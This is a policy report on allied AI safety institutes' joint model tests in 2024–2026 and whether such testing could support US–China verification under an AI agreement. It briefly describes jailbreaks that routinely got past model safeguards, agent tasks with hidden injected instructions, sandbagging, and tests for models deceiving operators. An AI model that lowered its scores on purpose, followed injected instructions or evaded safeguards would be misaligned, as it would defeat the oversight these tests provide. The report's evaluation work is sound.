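# Whether Joint Testing by Allied AI Safety Institutes Can Extend to the United States and China

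## The institutes, their network and the kinds of joint test

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. In 2024 and 2025, the institutes of several allied and friendly states held joint tests. In a joint test, two or more bodies plan an exercise together and compare the results, whether one of them runs it or all do. China does not belong to the network these institutes have formed. Whether the United States and China could test models together matters mainly because of proposals for an international agreement to pause or limit AI development. Under such an agreement, each state might have to check the other's claims about the safety of its models, and allied joint testing is the closest thing to this that governments already do.

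An agreement needs model testing only when its terms refer to what models can do or how safe they are. Many proposals instead limit the computing power that a developer may use to train a model, and inspectors can check this limit without querying the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two examples: inspectors count chips on site, or they re-run a piece of computing work to confirm that it happened as stated.

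Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO states and China have signed a cap on training compute, and asks what conditions should be met before they raise it. One possible condition is progress in safety. For example, developers might have to produce a system above a set level of capability that gives no harmful output while motivated testers spend a fixed time trying to provoke some. Of the types of condition that Finke grades, only progress in preparedness (safety research together with society's readiness for AI) scores "high" for accuracy, meaning that it tracks the real level of risk. It scores only "medium" for verifiability. Even a clearly written condition can leave the parties without evidence that they all trust, and Finke expects that the tools for checking the compute cap may be of little use for checking safety.

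Test results can also depend on who does the testing. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the same challenge was open to the public, several people did so within five days. A state that had to rely on the other side's testers would have reason to wonder whether they had missed failures that others would find.

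Tests would matter from the first day if the agreement limited capabilities directly, for instance by forbidding systems that can copy themselves without human help. Finke thinks such limits are possible but finds a compute cap more promising for now, partly because nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that parties could not game. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already suggested that reliable risk evaluations could become a minimum safety bar in a treaty, but it left the question of how to check compliance to future research.

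Writers on these agreements assume very little trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that governments do not trust each other to enforce the rules on themselves, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for states that spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. In the game-theoretic model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two rival countries can sustain a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. Safety research that both sides match and verify lets the pause last longer.

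### What the institutes are

The United Kingdom founded the first AI safety institute, and its founding paper is still a good guide to such institutes. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

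The paper gives two reasons for having the state do this work. The first is that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. The second is that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute's early priorities included a system's potential to help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons, the strength of its safeguards, and abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators. The need for sensitive knowledge makes international work harder, because some of an institute's most valuable tests draw on secrets that its government would hesitate to show anyone.

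The British and American governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States housed its institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards, and the institute got its first director in February 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from Japan's economy ministry (METI), lists the institute's provisional tasks as studying standards and methods for safety evaluation and working with its American and British counterparts. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank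 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats these three as a "first wave" of technical government institutions.

Singapore instead designated an existing research centre as its institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's announcement, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Two of the four have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the successor to the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has a different mandate.

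### The Network

The institutes' joint work grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), a short, non-binding document that ten countries and the European Union signed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed steps they might take: exchanging evaluations and data sets or creating them together, sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring harms, and promoting research security.

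China was not among the signatories, but at least one Chinese company signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that 16 firms from places including China and the United States signed these commitments and agreed to take input from governments and safety institutes when deciding which risks would be unmanageable.

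Signing the Seoul statement did not guarantee a place in the network. Germany and Italy had signed and appeared to be members. But *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024) reports that in September 2024 the US government confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya, which had not signed. Governments evidently chose the members without fixed entry criteria.

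The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Scientists from governments outside the Network also attended. On the opening day, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the Network had already completed one joint test, led by American, British and Singaporean experts. The same announcement introduced an American taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, whose aims included keeping adversaries from misusing American technology. The taskforce tied part of American testing more closely to the country's defence and intelligence agencies, while the United States was opening other testing to partners.

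In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members. The new name fits the Network's current work. It met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it finished its first guidance document, on how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports on that meeting, still lists ten members, without China.

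### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions with an answer key, that testers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can repeat the test, but the questions can then end up in models' training data. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note the concern that this overlap artificially inflates scores. The usual remedy is a private test set, which the tester keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on it.

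The way a developer distributes a model also affects what a tester can do. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and run the model on their own machines. The Network's first joint test was of an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can refuse them access or see what they ask. The American and British institutes had pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

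Open weights also allow unilateral testing, in which a state examines another state's model without that state's help or consent. This is not possible for a model that the developer has not released.

### Three purposes of a joint test

Two institutes can run the same questions on the same model for quite different reasons.

Institutes may test jointly to align their methods. Each gives the same model the same tasks, so any difference in scores must come from how they tested it. The model's actual score hardly matters. The Network's first exercise was of this kind. The U.S. Department of Commerce described its aim as exploring "methodological challenges" and reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Sharing methods openly suits this purpose. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, Network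 members agree that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results.

They may instead want to learn what a new model can do. The UK government described its institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and testing an unreleased model serves that mission directly. The main danger is underestimating the model, because a tester who fails to draw out an ability may conclude that it is absent. The institute's founding paper acknowledges that evaluations may not find the limits of a system's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. But a developer that also wants to know what its model can do has a reason to help.

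Or one party may want to check a claim made by another party it does not trust. Suppose a government states that its newest model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and a rival's restraint depends on this being true. Checking the claim involves both evaluation and verification, which Bucknall and colleagues distinguish. Evaluation uncovers information about a system, while verification confirms or refutes something a party has already asserted. In an example they take from earlier work, finding out what data a model learned from is an evaluation, while checking whether it learned from one particular dataset is a verification.

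Because of that distinction, they judge research on verification mechanisms to be easier for rivals to share than evaluation. Verification can often rely on what all parties already know, whereas a joint evaluation may give a rival privileged access to models and testing systems, or teach it techniques for getting more out of its own models. This is encouraging for checks on chips and computing power, but it helps less with claims about safety. The only direct way to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen is to evaluate it, so the checking party takes on the exposure that comes with evaluation and must also rule out deceit. It needs to know that the model being tested is the one the developer really uses (model identity), and that neither the model nor its developer has deliberately lowered the score (sandbagging).

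Bucknall and colleagues consider some areas safer for joint evaluation, such as testing whether models produce false or biased content. Rivals could start with those areas, but an agreement to limit AI would more likely focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The allied institutes built their tests to align methods and to learn what models can do. The Seoul statement concerns common scientific understanding and compatible techniques, and it has no provision for checking whether a member has told the truth, so the allied tests never had to withstand a participant who wanted them to fail. The allied experience is still relevant to rivals, because two states that score the same answers differently could hardly settle a dispute about a model's safety.

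Four conditions made those tests possible. The institutes had access to the models, either because the weights were open or because a developer granted it. They could accept showing one another enough of their tests and results to compare them. They had reason to believe the results, and among allies that trust can rest largely on good faith. Each also had a counterpart, a public body with the skill and authority to do its share.

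How demanding each condition is depends on the test's purpose. American and Chinese testers could align their methods using an open-weight model and a public benchmark. That would meet the access condition and most of the disclosure condition, and neither side would lose much if the result were wrong. To check a safety claim about a closed, unreleased model, they would need to meet all four conditions and could not rely on good faith in place of any of them.

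## What the joint tests of 2024 and 2025 did and found

Between October 2024 and July 2025, the institutes completed five joint tests. Three served mainly to align the institutes' testing methods. In the other two, the American and British institutes tested what unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do. The United States participated fully in the three tests of 2024 and at most marginally in the two of 2025.

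| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Joint leader |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autumn 2024 | One unreleased model | United States and United Kingdom, each with its own tests | Full |
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | One unreleased model | United States and United Kingdom, each with its own tests | Full |
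| Multilingual, published February and June 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore for harmful requests, United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Input on the cybersecurity strand; absent from the full report's list |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two models for fraud and data leakage, two for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leakage; United Kingdom, European Union and Australia for cybersecurity | None listed |

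### The pilot

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly in October and November 2024 to coordinate the pilot and analyse its results. They tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions, so a model that makes up answers loses marks. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The exercise was about method, so it mattered little that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) conceded. On a saturated benchmark, good models already score too close to the top to be told apart.

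On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the American team measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

The 6.5-point gap between the American and Singaporean scores was too large to be due to chance. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share (roughly, how much it would vary from one sample of questions to another) is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.51 percentage points for the American score and 0.83 for the Singaporean one. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.51² + 0.83²), or about 0.97 points. The gap would then be about 6.7 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.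 The runs were not independent, because the same model answered the same questions and would tend to get the same ones wrong. Allowing for that would make the standard error smaller and chance an even less likely explanation.

The teams found the cause by sharing their code and output logs and reading the transcripts together. Their software used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and different limits on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model could write. A model that has reasoned correctly gets no credit if the scoring program misses its answer or the text stops too early. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, about a quarter of a standard error from the American one. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American, or two standard errors, which is near the edge of what chance could explain.

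The original gap was about 86 questions. Anyone who saw only the percentages could have concluded that the Singaporean team had tested a weaker model. Only the code and the logs showed that the teams had scored the same model differently.

The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed because the teams prompted the model differently, and debugging could not have removed that difference. This benchmark uses an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave). The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. The Singaporean team gave it basic instructions and four examples, and got 77.5. The American team wrote much more prescriptive instructions, spent extra time improving them, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The highest and lowest scores are about 19 standard errors apart.

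The teams varied their prompts on purpose, so the differences between the three scores are not mistakes. They show how much a model's measured ability depends on the effort testers put into drawing it out. If an agreement had set a limit of 80 on this benchmark, Llama 3.1 would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean tests. The institutes responded by reporting a range of scores across different prompts, along with the choices behind each. That serves researchers well, but parties to an agreement would still have to decide which end of the range to compare with the limit.

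Only the American institute ran MMMLU, so there were no results to compare. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the gap may have come from the test, because the American team gave its worked examples in English even when testing other languages. When Network members discussed the results, they suggested that native speakers could help write examples in each language.

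### Two unreleased models

That same autumn, the American and British institutes also tested unreleased models together, under agreements with the developers. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes divided the work quite differently here. Each ran its own tasks with its own staff, though they discussed methods and helped each other interpret findings. They shared findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published them on 19 November.

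According to the technical report on the test by US AISI and UK AISI, staff first ran early versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks and checked the results for anything that might have limited the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. For many tasks, they set the model up as an agent. The model proposed an action, such as a computer command, the testers' software carried it out in an isolated environment, and the model received the result before proposing the next action.

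In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1 in the same way, this time covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The early version they received often made errors when calling tools or formatting its output. To work around this, the institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

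The cyber results allow the closest comparison between the two institutes. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model must find a hidden piece of text. The British institute used 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private, which experts had graded by difficulty. Both institutes also tested models that were already available, for comparison.

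| Model | American score (best comparison model) | British score on "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks (best comparison model) |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
| OpenAI's o1 | 45% (35%) | 46% (46%) |

The two institutes' results differed for both models. In the American test, the upgraded Sonnet was slightly behind the best model already available, and in the British test it was ahead. o1 was ten points ahead in the American test but level in the British one, and on easier tasks at the "technical non-expert" level it scored 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model.

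Small samples probably explain much of this. In the American tests, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges, the best comparison model solved 14, and o1 solved 18. Each of these scores has a standard error of about eight percentage points. But the two sets of tasks may also measure different skills, and since each institute reported results on its own set, the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both reports say that their comparisons between models help interpret the results but do not reliably rank the models.

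The other results also ranged from near ties to clearer leads. On the American institute's tasks that require an agent to improve another AI model, Sonnet achieved on average 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model. The British institute measured success rates of 66% for Sonnet and 64% for the best comparison model on software engineering, and 47% and 35% on general reasoning. Only the American institute published biology findings. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most practical research questions without tools, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software.

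The institutes' findings agreed most clearly on safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and the British testers used both public and private ones. Both routinely got past the version of the safeguards they tested. States that cannot agree on a common test could likewise reach the same finding with different methods, but only for failures that are easy to provoke.

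Two institutes can cover more in a short period of access if they run separate tests, but then neither can catch the other's errors the way the pilot caught the faulty comparison on GSM8K. If a parsing error had lowered the British scores for o1, the American results would not have revealed it.

The results are also closer to a lower bound on what the models could do than an upper bound. According to both reports, the testing period was short, real users would find better techniques, and the institutes spent much less on the models' attempts than it would cost to have people do the same tasks. For the o1 test, the American institute had specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts of the hacking attempts and judge how realistic the tasks were.

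### The multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the Network's second exercise, which addressed how to test a model fairly in many languages, a question MMMLU had left open. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), in February, in time for a summit in Paris. A full report followed in June.

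*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories of harm: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The prompts came from three existing data sets. The institutes translated them or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts.

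Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model then rated each response as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not. Each institute had people who knew the language check the model's ratings, usually for one to three languages, and the human rating stood where the two differed. Australia also ran the tests in Mandarin, and Japan in Japanese, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

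On average, the better of the two models gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Safeguards on intellectual property worked best in most languages. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages, trailing the best-performing language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

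The exercise was more informative about the judges. The judge model and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content, and the judge model passed the response because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The tested model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge model accepted this as factual, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

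The human verdicts also had problems. Most languages had few annotators, annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and the published figures come from a single run in each language. But Vij and colleagues report that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the model wrote, not from differences in how people judged it.

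Some disagreements came from differences in law rather than language. Canadian staff translated the Cantonese prompts into the Hong Kong dialect but judged the responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts useless. For example, the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a request that would have infringed it elsewhere was harmless there. American and Chinese testers would meet this problem far more often, since their countries' laws differ widely on privacy, speech and crime. They would do better with questions whose answers do not depend on a legal system, such as whether a piece of code breaks into a computer.

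In a smaller cybersecurity strand of the exercise, the British institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal benchmark that France had supplied. Japan and South Korea contributed translations. Having learned from the pilot, the members settled every prompt before testing began. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said this sped up the review and spared the teams from having to reconcile their logs later.

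The United States last appears in this strand. The February account mentions American "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests. The full report names institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but none from the United States. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the same list.

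### The agent exercise

By mid-2025 the Network had moved on to agents, which give testers much more to disagree about. The results of the Network's third exercise appeared on 17 July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the work. The participants were the same nine as in the multilingual exercise, again without the United States. (The announcement by Japan AISI speaks of ten countries in both exercises, one more than either full report lists.)

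*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of testing. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages (English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu) and 132 simulated tools that an agent could call, such as a mock email service.

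Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for instance to send private data to a stranger. A third group consisted of innocent requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password.

Singapore ran the main tests in every language on its own testing software, Moonshot. The other institutes translated the tasks and tools, then read and labelled the agents' actions in the languages they knew. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English tasks. Using one team's software for all the main tests avoided the kind of mismatch that had caused problems in the pilot, but it also meant that the exercise could not show whether another institute would have got the same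 results with its own software. France and South Korea did run some variations. South Korea changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety.

The two models tested as agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Their pass rates varied by language, from about 33% to 57% for the first and from about 14% to 35% for the second. These rates are far lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but not every failure involved harm. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not complete one for technical reasons. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution.

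Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canadian staff found that one model leaked less in Farsi than in English when the request was innocent. They concluded that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi and at using translated tools, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. If an agreement relied on such a test, a model could meet a safety requirement because it was weak, then fail it after an upgrade.

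With only 156 tasks per language, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about four points, so two languages would have to differ by about eleven points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The better model's pass rates, 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, differ by less than that. Inconsistent reporting adds some uncertainty too, since this model's English pass rate is 57% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter.

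Judging agents proved harder than judging answers to questions. The institutes used two judge models this time and kept the models' verdicts off the main sheet where the human annotators recorded theirs, to avoid influencing the annotators. The better judge disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%.

The judge models were usually more lenient than the human annotators. In one task a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent. In others the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance and some judge models counted as a pass. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the annotators. A Chinese–American test would depend mainly on Mandarin and English, and the two sides could not assume that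 a judge model errs in the same direction in both.

The United Kingdom led the other strand, on cybersecurity. It ran the tests with Australia and the European Union's AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also records. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The three testing teams first ran the same baseline, with two openly released models, ten attempts at every task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then ran its own variations, changing some settings and holding the rest constant.

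The choice of benchmark made the most difference by far. On Intercode, a set of 79 tasks, the two models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts. On Cybench they succeeded in about 11% and 8%. By comparison, changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. More randomness lowered the scores of one model but not the other. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models on this point and contradicts its own detailed analysis.)

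The cybersecurity teams tried only two alternative prompts, both modest changes to one that already worked. That may explain why the prompt mattered less than in the pilot, where it moved the score on SQuAD2.0 by more than nine points. Seah and colleagues warn that larger changes might matter more. Two governments designing a test should agree on the tasks first, because a threshold such as "solves fewer than 20% of hacking challenges" means nothing until both sides know which challenges it covers.

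Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models could probably have worked around most of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the tested models could do.

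No American body is listed among the participants, but the cybersecurity teams used American code, a version of Cybench that CAISI had built and published.

### The same tasks on two systems

Singapore and South Korea then ran a bilateral exercise to see whether two institutes that tested the same agents on separate systems would agree, which the earlier agent exercise had left unclear. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported the first results in January 2026. Each institute ran three models through 11 office and customer-service scenarios, ten times each, for 660 runs in all. The scenarios tested whether an agent would leak data during ordinary work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, with no attacker involved.

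The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main settings but built their own test systems. Both used another model to play the human user. In South Korea's system, the agent called this simulated user as a tool when it had a question, while Singapore's software passed the conversation back and forth between the agent and the simulated user. The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026 and by then covered 12 tasks. It explains that the institutes kept such differences on purpose, to observe the same problem under different conditions.

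The best model completed its task correctly and handled all data safely in 39% of Singapore's runs, but in only 8% of South Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and the software around the model. The gap is far larger than the one on GSM8K, even though the two institutes are friendly and designed the tasks together.

The scoring rule explains part of the gap because it magnifies small differences. Each task had between 5 and 15 criteria, and a run counted as fully correct and safe only if it met every one that applied. If an agent meets each of ten independent criteria 85% of the time, it meets all ten in about 20% of runs. If it meets each one 75% of the time, it meets all ten in only about 6%. When the institutes instead counted the share of individual safety criteria that the best model met, the results were much closer, at 84% in Singapore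 and 79% in South Korea.

The two institutes also ranked the three models in the same order. The models were fully safe 57%, 36% and 14% of the time in Singapore's runs, and 35%, 14% and 3% of the time in South Korea's. Two rivals with their own test systems might therefore agree that one model is safer than another long before they agree on whether a model meets a fixed standard. An agreement between them could require each new model to do at least as well as a named older one that both sides can test, though no states that distrust each other have tried this in a joint test.

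A single score can be misleading. In South Korea's runs, the weakest model met 60% of the safety criteria that applied, the same share as the middle model. But 82% of its criteria never applied, because it failed before reaching the step where it might have leaked anything.

More precise criteria seem to have helped with judging. The institutes asked the judge model whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". When people checked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the judge about safety in 18% of cases in both countries, and about whether the agent had done the task correctly in 6% of cases in one country and 7% in the other. The two institutes had nearly the same error rates despite using separate systems. The tasks and models had changed since 2025, so these figures do not prove that judging had improved.

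### The Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science drew on part of this experience in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer, and covers existing tests that a computer can grade. Most of these tests measure what a model can do.

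The document offers a way to think about the disagreement over SQuAD2.0 by separating how testers score a model's outputs from how they get the model to produce them. Testers comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but they can use different prompts and settings. A tester who wants to know whether one prompt works better than another should hold everything else constant, while a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt that suits that model. By this standard, the American team's extra work on its prompts was appropriate for measuring the model's full ability, and the British team's basic prompt was appropriate for a different purpose.

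Testers who can adjust prompts may tune them to the same questions they report on, which would overstate the result. The Network therefore advises splitting the questions into three separate groups: a handful (for example, two to five) for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for improving the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the last group while tuning.

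Other advice addresses the kinds of problems the joint tests ran into. Testers should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the exact version of the model, the company that served it, the version of the testing code and all the settings. The pilot's teams used records like these to explain Singapore's low score. Testers should also try a few questions before starting a full run, report the uncertainty of every result, and check a judge model's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. The document also recommends preregistration, which the pilot's teams had already suggested in 2024. Testers would write down and approve their experiments before they get the model.

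The Network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large discrepancies. These can reveal that a model is performing worse than it should because of how it is being run, for instance because a provider has compressed it to save computing power. This advice would be awkward for rivals to follow, because it works best when testers can treat the developer's figures as honest, as allies usually can. A state checking a rival's claim about a model cannot use the same claim to confirm that its test is working, and for an unreleased model there may be no other published scores.

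The United States was absent from the later exercises but has continued to shape the methods for joint testing. The document builds on guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and refers readers to a joint paper by CAISI and the British institute on how to analyse logs. CAISI had also hosted the Network's San Diego meeting, and said that the consensus emerging there reflected many of its own efforts (CAISI, 2026).

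The guidance leaves out much of what an agreement on dangerous AI would need. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments by subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves agents to other guidance, although many of its practices apply to them. The AI Security Institute reports that the Network will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

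## Access to the models

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the kind of access it has. The table lists five degrees of access.

| Degree of access | What a tester can do | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send questions to a released model on the developer's servers | The developer, which can close the account |
| Interface before release | Do the same with a model that the public cannot use yet | The developer |
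| Safeguards reduced or removed | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse | The developer |
| Downloaded weights | Run the model on its own machines, alter it and strip out its safeguards | Nobody, once the weights are public |
| Internal records | Read training logs and incident reports, and question staff | The developer, and possibly its government |

The degrees do not form a simple ladder, because downloaded weights give a tester more freedom than any interface.

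Only two of the allied exercises, the American–British tests of 2024, depended on a developer's consent. They come closest to what rivals would need under an agreement. Most of the others used open-weight models, which the institutes could test without permission. None of the published accounts describes access to a developer's internal records.

### How the American and British institutes got in

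The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and hold at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model".

The memorandum gave neither institute access to unreleased models. Private companies owned the models, so the governments could not offer each other access. The governments also agreed to share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed. A developer could therefore use its contract with one institute to limit what the other learned, even though the two countries were close allies.

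On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the American institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

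Less than two months later, Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which US AISI and UK AISI had already tested during what they call "a limited period of pre-deployment access". Anthropic could have refused, and it decided when the access began and ended. The arrangement worked because the company wanted the findings and had little reason to fear what either government would do with them. An American company would have much more reason to fear testing by the Chinese government.

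### American access in late 2026

The American government now has far more access to AI models than it did in 2024. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

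Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a model's refusal to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) shows little about whether it could write one. Experts from across the government may take part in the tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

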